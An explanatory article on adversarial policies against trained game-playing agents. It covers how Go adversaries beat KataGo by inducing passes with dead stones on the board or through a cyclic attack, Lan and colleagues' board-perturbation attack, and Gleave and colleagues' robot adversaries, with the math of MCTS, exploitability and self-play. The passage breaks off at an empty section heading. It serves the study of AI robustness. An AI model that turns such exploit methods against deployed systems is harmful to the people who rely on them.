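# Adversarial policies: how trained game-playing agents are beaten through legal moves

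## Background: self-play, game search and the rules of Go

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that beats one particular trained agent by exploiting that agent's errors, using only legal moves. It can be bad at the game in every other respect. In the best-known case, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) built Go programs that lose to human amateurs but beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human professional. Researchers had earlier found the same kind of weakness in simulated robots that compete in simple physical games. Understanding how this can happen requires a rough knowledge of how such agents learn and look ahead, and of a few rules of Go.

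### Policies and self-play

A policy is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. For a Go program, the situation is a board position and the actions are the legal moves. For a simulated robot, the situation is roughly where the bodies are and how they are moving, and the actions are forces at the joints. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it plays. Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, which in a board game is usually just a win or a loss at the end, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more probable.

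In self-play, an agent learns a two-player game by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. The opponent improves as the agent does, so the games stay instructive, and nobody has to collect expert games. But the agent trains only against opponents that resemble it, which is one reason self-play in practice does not guarantee safety from exploitation.

Go was difficult for computers for a long time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about $10^{170}$ and the choices per turn at roughly 250, far too many for brute force, and the hand-written evaluation formulas that had worked in chess failed in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from 30 million positions from human expert games, then from self-play, and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.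 Its successor AlphaZero applied the method to other games, as the title of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) indicates (shogi is Japanese chess), and people now call the whole family of methods "AlphaZero-style" training.

### How an AlphaZero-style program trains

The network has two main outputs, or heads, on top of a shared body. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move. The value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, the program runs a search that uses both heads to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the policy head would alone.

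Training exploits that difference. The program plays a game against itself, searching at every turn. For each position $s$ it stores the search's preferences over moves, $\pi$, and once the game is over it adds the result, $z$. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that the policy head's output $p$ moves towards $\pi$ and the value head's output $v$ moves towards $z$. AlphaGo Zero did this by minimising

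$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. So the policy head learns to copy the search and the value head learns to predict the winner. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, which gives the policy head something better to copy, and so on for millions of games.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much search adds. It used middle-game positions from games between strong amateurs, leaving out those whose outcome was already clear. A recent KataGo network without search picked the same move as KataGo with a 400-step search in 74.0% of positions. The amateurs had played that move 39.5% of the time, and a random legal move would match it 0.35% of the time. The network is therefore already very good without search, but search still changes its move in about a quarter of positions.

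### One search, step by step

The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, with the current position at the root. Wang and colleagues describe the version that AlphaGo and KataGo share, apart from small differences.

Each step starts with selection. The search walks down from the root, and at a position $x$ where the program is to move it goes to the child $c$ with the highest score

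$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value estimates collected so far at $c$ and below it, $p(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $S$ counts the positions in the tree at and below a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has hardly tried. Where the opponent is to move, the signs flip and the walk takes the lowest score, with the program's own network also supplying the guesses about the opponent's moves. (The Go adversaries use a modified search that drops this last assumption.)

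The walk ends at the first position that is not yet in the tree. One head of the network estimates the chance of winning from that position, and the other gives a probability for each possible next move. If the game is already over, the search uses the true result instead of the estimate. The search then adds this value to the running average of every position on the path back to the root.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the tree has 17 positions: the root, 13 under move A and 3 under move B. Move A has an average of 0.52 and a policy probability of 0.6, so it scores $0.52 + 0.6 \times 4/14 \approx 0.69$. Move B has an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.3, so it scores $0.55 + 0.3 \times 4/4 = 0.85$, and the next walk goes to B. If that walk reaches a strong reply for the opponent and the value head returns 0.07, B's average drops to 0.43 and its score to about 0.68. A now scores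 about 0.70, so the following walk goes back to A.

When the search budget runs out, the program picks each move $c$ with probability proportional to $S(c)^{1/\tau}$, where $S(c)$ is the number of times the search visited that move. A low "temperature" $\tau$ makes it nearly always choose the most-visited move. *A Deep Dive into Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a programming tutorial by Modern Descartes, implements the procedure in a short Python function that returns the most-visited child. Counting visits is safer than choosing the move with the best average, because one lucky evaluation can produce a high average, but a move collects many visits only if its average stays high.

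Each such step is called a visit, and the amount a program searches is usually measured in visits per move. With 1 visit, the program evaluates only the current position and plays from its policy head, which is what "no search" means in the Go experiments. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits per move. The economics survey loosely calls these "simulated games", but each one normally stops at the first new position. These searches are small compared with those of older engines. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in chess and 16,000 in Go, while Stockfish, the conventional chess engine it beat, examined 70 million.

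The search therefore depends heavily on the network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. It can correct a bad first guess if it reaches positions that the value head evaluates accurately. If the value head makes the same error throughout the lines explored, the error remains because the search averages those evaluations.

### Adversarial examples

Neural networks were known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples well before anyone attacked Go programs. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier gives the wrong label. The attacker finds these changes by computing how the classifier's error depends on the pixels and adjusting them to increase it, much as training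 adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Wang and colleagues note that this works even on classifiers that match or surpass people on ordinary images, and that training on altered images helps somewhat but takes a lot of computation. They also describe a version for Go by Lan and colleagues (2022), who got KataGo to play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can force the opponent's moves has easier ways to win. A real player can influence the opponent's input only by playing.

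### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Black starts, so White gets compensation points called komi (6.5 in Wang and colleagues' games). A stone never moves, but the opponent can capture it.

KataGo's published rules define the rest precisely. Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a group; diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with exactly one liberty is in atari, and a player who fills the last liberty captures the whole group and takes its stones off the board. In this position, away from the edge, X is Black and O is White:

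```
. X X . .
X O O . .
. X X . .
```

White's two stones have one liberty left, the point to their right. If Black plays there, Black captures both stones and removes them from the board. If White plays there first, the group grows to three stones and has three liberties, so it escapes for now. A group of any size or shape, including a closed ring, is captured whole when it loses its last liberty.

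An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with a single one-point eye is still in danger, because the opponent can fill all the outside liberties and then play in the eye to capture. Two separate eyes make a group safe, because a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye remains. Groups without two eyes often end up in a race, where each side tries to fill the other's liberties first and a miscount can lose dozens of stones. Under KataGo's rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with any number of moves in a row.

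Captures can also repeat indefinitely. In a ko, one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately recapture, restoring the previous position. The ko rule forbids this immediate recapture, and positional superko more broadly forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. A player who wants to retake a ko therefore first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. A long exchange of such threats is called a ko fight.

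A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and under the rules common in computer Go, two passes in a row end the game. People and programs then score the board differently. Human players normally stop with dead stones still on the board, meaning stones that their owner could not save if the opponent attacked them. They agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

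Go programs need scoring rules that a computer can apply without the players discussing which stones are dead, and the usual choice is the Tromp-Taylor rules. According to the University of Alberta's summary, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* says that the rules are not widely used, but the version without suicide moves is common among Go programmers and close to the Chinese rules, according to the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*. The rules do not remove dead stones before scoring. Suppose Black has walled off a connected area of 20 points with one hopeless white stone inside. Two people using Chinese-style counting would remove the stone and give Black 20 points. Under plain Tromp-Taylor scoring, the 19 empty points reach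 both colours and count for nobody, while White gets a point for the stone. The difference is 21 points, so a program has to capture such stones before it passes. Wang and colleagues used a slightly milder version, also the most common one in KataGo's training, which first removes enemy stones enclosed by pass-alive groups. Any other dead stone stays on the board and affects the score.

### KataGo

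KataGo is a free, open-source Go program that David Wu first released in February 2019. It learns only from self-play with network-guided tree search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu's paper on the original system, reports a fifty-fold reduction in computation over comparable methods. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo overtook the final model of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Part of the reduction comes from extra network heads that predict things like who will own each point at the end of the game. These predictions speed up learning but are not used to choose moves. KataGo also receives some hand-designed inputs specific to Go, and it trains under many rule sets, with the current rules included in the network's input.

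KataGo's repository describes three major training runs on private machines, supported by the trading firm Jane Street, before the project moved to volunteers. The public run began in November 2020. By mid-November 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed about 106 million training games, and the run had produced 958 networks. The main network in Wang and colleagues' experiments came from this run in 2022 and took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train. They estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. They rate its strength without search at the level of a top-100 European player in one passage and as "competitive with top professionals" in another. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) studies how far KataGo is from perfect play on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can settle.

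The program has changed considerably since those experiments. In March 2022, version 1.11.0 replaced the search tree with a graph, so different move orders that lead to the same position can share their results. Until 2026, the main run used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Version 1.17.0, in July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which can relate any two points on the board within a single layer. The run began switching its self-play to transformers in late August. As of November 2026, the latest release is 1.18.1, from 24 August, and the newest network, a transformer named kata1-tf3-b11c768-s12382M-d6533M, is also the strongest with a reliable rating. The developers suspect that training problems are still limiting the transformers' performance.

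Those ratings are based on about 2.1 million games, all between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warn that the ratings may still be mildly inflated because no outside program takes part.

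## What an adversarial policy is and how it is measured

Wang and colleagues took their definition of the attack from earlier work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave an attacker control of one player in a two-player game and tested whether the attacker could make the other player fail through its moves alone. The attacker could not alter the other player's sensors, memory or code.

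### The game with a frozen victim

Gleave and colleagues model the contest as a two-player Markov game. In such a game, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and on what the two players do in it. With $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim, the game is

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)).$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, and $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each player. $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are their rewards. The games discussed here are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses.

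Learning to win such a game is normally a moving target, because the opponent is learning too. Gleave and colleagues remove that difficulty by fixing the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. From the attacker's side, the victim is then just part of the environment, like gravity or the floor, and the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning. Its transitions and rewards have the victim built in:

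$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the victim's action $a_\nu$ is a random draw from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$. The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ with the highest expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the adversary's reward at step $t$. At each step, $\pi_\alpha$ picks an action, $T_\alpha$ produces the next state, and $R'_\alpha$ sets the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Gleave and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a win after 100 steps counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. They gave a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

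In Go, the adversary places a stone, KataGo replies, and the next state is the board with both stones on it. $T_\alpha$ includes KataGo's choice of reply, so an attacker can know the rules of Go perfectly and still not know $T_\alpha$. The attacker therefore has to learn by trial and error. The formula also gives the same reward for a win by skill as for a win by the victim's blunder, so training tends to favor whichever is easier to achieve.

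The assumption that the victim is frozen is realistic for many systems. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the model also lets an attacker train against the exact policy it will later face. A victim that kept learning from its defeats would be harder to exploit.

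### Levels of access

An attacker with black-box access sees only what the victim does, not its weights or the activity inside its network. Gleave and colleagues worked with this level of access, but they assumed unlimited play against the victim and trained each adversary for 20 million time steps. A company can remove much of this advantage by limiting how often outsiders can query its system.

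With gray-box access, the attacker can also run the victim's network on inputs of its own choosing. Wang and colleagues assumed this level of access, which lets an adversary query KataGo's policy head during its own search about positions that have not yet arisen in the game. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this access, even if the program is commercial and outsiders cannot inspect its internals.

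White-box access adds the victim's weights. An attacker could then calculate how each weight contributes to a mistake, or start training from a copy of the victim. KataGo's weights are public, so Wang and colleagues could have done either, but they ruled out both and started their adversary from random weights. They also chose a random start because it encourages the adversary to explore strange ways of playing, while a copy of KataGo that trained further might just have become a better Go player.

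The levels of access overlap. An attacker who sees only moves can train a second network to imitate the victim and then query that network instead, though the results are less accurate. Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary on Go programs it had never played against, which they call an extreme case of a black-box attack.

### Attacks on the input

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents changed what the agent observed, such as by adding faint noise to its camera image. Gleave and colleagues object that real attackers rarely have this power. A pedestrian can step into a car's view but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can add to a rival's data by sending orders to an exchange but cannot rewrite anyone else's orders.

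The Go attack that Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* is a borderline case. They took positions from game records and added either one black and one white stone, or a single stone and a pass. The added stones had to be useless, which they checked with a strong "examiner", a Go program with 800 steps of search. Each stone could change the estimated win rate by no more than a pass would. They also placed the stones only inside areas that already belonged to one side, where a human player can see that they have no effect. The attack on the program's choice of move succeeded if the program played well in the original position but chose a move that greatly reduced its win rate in the altered one.

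The examiner could make the same mistake as the program under test, so Lan and colleagues had it evaluate the altered position after the move that had been best in the original. If that move was still good, the evaluation would show this even if the examiner's own network no longer suggested the move.

The attack worked on more than 90% of positions when the programs played without search. When KataGo used 50 steps of search, the attack still made it play a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. Amateur players who reviewed the results agreed that 90% of the examples led to an obviously inferior move. In one position, KataGo could kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. After the attack added two useless stones elsewhere, KataGo played E11 to save four black stones instead. Search did not correct the mistake because the policy head now gave E1 too low a probability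 for 50 steps to discover the move's value.

These positions are legal, but an opponent cannot bring them about. KataGo's network takes recent moves as part of its input, and Wang and colleagues note that this history implies that KataGo itself chose a seemingly poor move on its previous turn. An opponent can waste only its own turns. Lan and colleagues accept any legal position because a human can play on from it, which is a fair standard for a program that people use to analyse positions they set up. Their attack finds mistakes in the network, whereas an adversarial policy must also steer a real game to a position where the victim makes one.

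### Stronger players and the non-transitivity test

A win rate alone does not distinguish an attack from ordinary improvement. Suppose somebody trains KataGo for another year and the new version beats the old one in 97% of games. Nobody would call this an attack, although the new version uses only legal moves and wins because the old version makes mistakes, as an adversarial policy does.

Wang and colleagues measure how much computation the adversary uses, both in training and during play, along with its win rate. This rules out adversaries that win only by training for longer or searching more deeply than the victim. It would not rule out a better Go player trained with little computation by some far more efficient method, but Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack too.

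Researchers look for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and that third player beats the adversary. In Go, the third player can be a human amateur, who would have no chance if the adversary were better at Go than its victim, KataGo. Gleave and colleagues found a similar cycle among their robots. When they hid the adversary's position from the victim, the victim beat the adversary but did worse against normal opponents.

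A cycle is good evidence that the adversary exploits something specific to its victim, but the absence of a cycle doesn't rule this out, because a strong player could also use a special trick against KataGo.

### Flaws in the rules

A player can also win through a fault in the game rather than a weakness in the opponent. If a server had a bug that awarded a win to whoever played last in a certain corner, anyone could use it, and the loser's skill would hardly matter. A reasonable test is whether a competent player who knew the rules in force would lose in the same way, in which case the fault is in the rules.

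The first Go adversary is a borderline case. It won by getting KataGo to pass while dead stones were still on the board, and Tromp-Taylor scoring does not remove dead stones. Lan and colleagues dismiss this attack because people normally apply those rules only after capturing the dead stones, and on any realistic judgment of the final board KataGo had won. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo was trained and configured to use exactly these rules. Their argument is the stronger one on whether the attack meets the definition, because a player who knew the scoring would have captured the stones before passing. But Lan and colleagues are right that the attack is little evidence of how well KataGo understands Go. Their objection does not apply to the later cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures the victim's stones.

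### Why the definition stays with zero-sum games

Gleave and colleagues mention an earlier study that pitted autonomous vehicles against an adversarial car. They left driving out of their experiments because it is a collaborative game, in which even the optimal policy may be exploitable.

An adversarial policy's success doesn't show that its opponent made an error. For example, two cars might reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Waiting takes a few seconds, and a collision is far worse. If one car never brakes, the other's best choice is to wait, so the reckless car always crosses first, even against a perfect driver. An adversarial car might also cause a real error, such as by moving in a way that makes the other car swerve into a wall. Telling the two cases apart requires a standard of good driving that is separate from the outcome.

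The value of a two-player zero-sum game provides a standard for judging the victim's play. It is the best result each side can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. If an adversary averages more than its guaranteed result over many games, the victim must have made mistakes.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a policy can lose in the worst case. A best response to a policy is an opponent's policy that does as well as possible against it, and the exploitability is what this opponent gains beyond the value of the game. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the definition for a pair of policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$, one for each seat at the table. In a zero-sum game it comes down to

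$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u_1(b(\pi_2), \pi_2) + u_2(b(\pi_1), \pi_1)\big],$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $b(\pi_2)$ is a best response to $\pi_2$. Averaging over both seats cancels any advantage that comes from moving first. An exploitability of zero means that the two policies form a Nash equilibrium: neither player could gain by switching policy alone.

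Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0, so the value of the game is 0. In this example, a player chooses rock with probability 0.5, and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
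| Scissors | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

An opponent who mixes these choices gets a weighted average of the three payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest. The best response is therefore to always play paper, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game. If the player chose each option a third of the time, all three payoffs would be zero.

Constant paper is a very poor policy, with an exploitability of 1, because anyone who notices can play scissors every time. It also passes the non-transitivity test, because it beats the rock-heavy player, the rock-heavy player beats constant scissors, and constant scissors beats constant paper. So a best response to one player does not need to be good against anyone else. Similarly, the Go adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

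Nobody can compute a best response to a Go program exactly. Timbers and colleagues note that exact calculation was feasible for one form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, but Go has far more. An adversary instead provides a lower bound, because the best possible opponent wins at least as much as the adversary does.

Wang and colleagues report that their cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1 gives

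$$0.973 - 0.027 = 0.946.$$

If the adversary played each colour in half of the games, KataGo's exploitability at this setting is therefore at least about 0.95, give or take 0.02 for chance, out of a maximum of 1. The even split matters because a komi of 6.5 points rules out ties, so one colour always wins under perfect play. An opponent who always had that colour could win every game even if the victim made no mistakes. With an even split, a perfect player would win at least half of the games.

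Exploitability is a blunt measure in a game like Go, and a figure near 1 doesn't show that a program is weak overall. A program that always plays the same move in the same position might make only one fatal mistake, which an opponent can reach with either colour. A perfect opponent would beat it every time, so its exploitability is 1, the same as that of a program that resigns on the first move. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo must have weak spots, since optimal play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. They expected these to be hard to find, because self-play tends to expose easy exploits and train the agent out of them. The interesting result is that they found one with little effort.

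Timbers and colleagues show the same problem in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. They compared a player who folds every hand with one produced by seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Their exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but a learning opponent found it harder to exploit the second. How quickly an opponent improves during training therefore provides information that exploitability alone does not.

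### Learned best responses to AlphaZero

The Go experiments by Timbers and colleagues are the closest parallel to those of Wang and colleagues. Timbers and colleagues also freeze the agent and train an opponent against it with reinforcement learning and tree search. During its search, the opponent uses the agent's own policy to choose the agent's moves.

They first tested the method where they knew the right answer. Against an opponent that moves at random, it collected at least 95% of the available reward in nearly all of the games they tried. They then attacked two agents that they had trained in the style of AlphaZero. The first agent's value head learned from the final result of each game, and the second's learned from an estimate 25 steps ahead. The first agent was clearly weaker, winning only 23.25% of its games against the second, but it was harder to exploit. The learned opponent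 beat it in roughly 20% of games and beat the second agent in about 40%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because both win rates are only lower bounds. Timbers and colleagues later raised the win rate to around 90% by training their opponent in stages, starting against AlphaZero with 1 search step per move and going up to 800. The earlier figures of 20% and 40% therefore reflected the difficulty of training the opponent as well as the weakness of the agents. Wang and colleagues read the published graph in more detail and put the win rate at 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 search steps. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 search steps played at least at the level of a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

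Poker results show even more clearly that a failed or modest attack doesn't establish how exploitable the victim is, because an attack's winnings are only a lower bound. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, the method of Timbers and colleagues won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. An older, hand-designed method had won 522 or 763 against the original Slumbot, depending on which bets it could make. The older method won about 4,000 when its designers made it play passively for the first two betting rounds.

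### Why self-play leaves agents exploitable

Self-play pits an agent against an opponent that is trying to beat it throughout training, so we might expect it to prevent all this, and in an idealised form it does. In fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s, each player repeatedly works out a best response to the average of all the opponent's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium.

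The average is essential because a player that learns only to beat its latest self can repeat the same cycle without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, it would switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time. Fictitious play switches more slowly because it responds to the whole record of past play. After one round of rock and three of paper, scissors is the best response, and it remains so until it has been played often enough to make rock better. Over many rounds, each option's share of the total approaches a third.

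Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when the simpler procedure is safe. They write $\phi(v, w)$ for how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and results depend only on the difference:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

In a transitive game, an agent that beats its previous version has also improved against everyone else, so self-play steadily produces stronger agents. A game is cyclic if each agent's results average to zero over all opponents, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A low-rated agent can therefore beat a particular high-rated opponent if the cyclic part of that pairing is large enough. Elo-type ratings in chess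 and Go cannot represent this, because they derive the chance of winning from the difference between two ratings.

In practice, self-play usually includes games against older copies of the agent, and the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were trained this way. This makes the agent less likely to forget how to beat its past selves, but it does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Neural network training changes the weights in small steps, so it can settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player even though a completely different policy would win. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work on such agents because an adversary that starts from random weights will probably begin far from the victim's style of play and need not end up near it.

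A narrower problem is that the agent has practised only against opponents like itself. Timbers and colleagues describe an unfamiliar but legal style of play as a form of distribution shift, meaning that the agent meets situations unlike those in its training. Earlier research had found agents so closely adapted to their training partners that they failed against any new opponent. Gleave and colleagues reject this explanation for their robots, which could beat a range of opponents, so self-play had missed something more specific.

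### Does non-transitivity fade with skill?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles occur mainly among players of middling skill, which would make them matter less for a program as strong as KataGo. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of non-transitivity as the width. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, and wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another. It narrows again towards perfect play. Balduzzi also co-wrote this paper, but the two works suggest different expectations for a superhuman Go program trained by self-play.

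Czarnecki and colleagues first prove that the middle of the spinning top can be very wide, by showing that Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each beating the next. Each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its early stones. It reads the opponent's number and looks up in a table which of them should win. The one that should lose can always resign, so any pattern of wins and losses is possible. Nobody trying to win would play like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the middle of the top.

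Their evidence for the narrowing is experimental. For each of a set of games, they generated about 1,000 agents from conventional search programs, varying the search depth and random seed, and added some agents that tried to lose. They found the mixture of agents that forms an equilibrium, set those agents aside as the top cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. The clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the strongest and weakest agents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records from online chess servers, and found it again by counting rock-paper-scissors cycles among the strategies.

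Wang and colleagues take the hypothesis to imply that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, but they found the opposite. How badly this damages the hypothesis depends on the version. In the simplest version, a game's strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it. A cycle can then exist only within a single layer, so KataGo, its adversary and a human amateur would all have to belong to the same one, which would leave the idea of a layer with little meaning. The version based on clusters is weaker and allows individual upsets, because it requires only that the best mixture of strategies from a stronger cluster at least break even against the best mixture from a weaker one.

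The choice of players tested matters more than either definition. The agents in these experiments were ordinary search programs, Go was played on a 3-by-3 board, and the chess records came from ordinary games. None of these samples included an opponent that an algorithm had trained against one particular player. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned a year earlier that an agent that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better, because they had never seen scissors.

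Czarnecki and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn that a learning algorithm asked to beat a given opponent may find a very weak strategy that does so, and they cite exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. They conclude that non-transitivity may be a much bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people. Their results in small games also favour training against a large and varied population, since learning cycled when the population was small and usually reached the strongest strategies once it was big enough.

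## Adversarial opponents in simulated robot games

Gleave and colleagues found the first adversarial policies in simple contests between simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In two of the four games, the adversary usually won without ever standing up.

### The games and the victims

Trapit Bansal and colleagues built the games in 2018 in MuJoCo, a program that simulates bodies, joints and contact forces. Each agent's network receives the position, velocity and contact forces of the agent's own joints and the positions of the opponent's joints, rather than camera images.

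| Game | Bodies | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Humanoids | The kicker (the victim) wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it stays near the goal. | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoids | The runner (the victim) wins by reaching the finish line. Otherwise the blocker wins. | 1 |
| Sumo Humans | Humanoids | A player wins by still standing after the other has fallen. | 3 |
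| Sumo Ants | Four-legged "ants" | Same as Sumo Humans. | 4 |

Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps, where a timestep is one round of observing and acting. They also published the opponents from this training, which serve as the normal opponents in the comparisons below. Most of the detailed experiments use You Shall Not Pass, which has only one victim.

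### Training the adversary

The attack uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy and estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then makes the better actions more probable by maximising, over the whole batch,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

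Here $A$ is the estimate for an action, and $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Gleave and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable in one update doesn't increase PPO's objective any further. This keeps a single lucky batch from changing the policy drastically.

The adversary was rewarded only for winning, so it was not explicitly trained to confuse the victim. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as the victims had, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random starting points and reported the best one's results over 1,000 games.

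In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86% of games, while the normal blocker won 47%. Instead of blocking the runner, the adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the two touching.

### Hiding the adversary from the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary was simply blocking the runner in an odd but effective way. They replaced the runner's input about its opponent's joints with fixed numbers from a typical starting position, so the opponent appeared never to move. The runner still had full information about its own body, and its weights were unchanged. They then played this "masked" runner against the normal blocker and the same adversary.

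| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

The masked runner, which could not see its opponent's position, did much worse than the unmasked runner against the normal blocker, as expected, but it won 99% of games against the adversary. If the adversary won by obstruction, it would have stopped the masked runner too, so it must beat the unmasked runner through what that runner observes of its opponent's position.

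The test also shows that the runner made real errors, since it could have reached the line almost every time by ignoring its opponent. Gleave and colleagues point out that extra information never makes an ideal Bayesian reasoner worse off on average, because such a reasoner can always disregard it, which the trained runner failed to do.

Masking removes the whole input, so it can't show which features of the adversary's posture harm the victim's play. It also can't show whether the adversary had to search for a special posture or any unfamiliar one would have worked.

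### Would any strange opponent do?

Gleave and colleagues tried two other strange opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force at its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, but they won 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend.

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner got past a randomly flailing blocker more than 99% of the time. Random flailing is also unlike anything from self-play, so this result is good evidence that strange behavior alone is not enough to beat the runner. The result in Sumo Humans is weaker evidence, because a humanoid that applies no force will presumably collapse, and a wrestler that falls first loses whether or not it confused its opponent. In Kick and Defend, the kicker apparently fails to score in many games even without a competent goalkeeper, and an adversary's wins may include many of these failures.

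Gleave and colleagues conclude that most victims cope with unfamiliar observations unless someone has optimised the observations against them. This seems right for the runner, but the case is weaker for the other victims.

### Activity inside the victim's network

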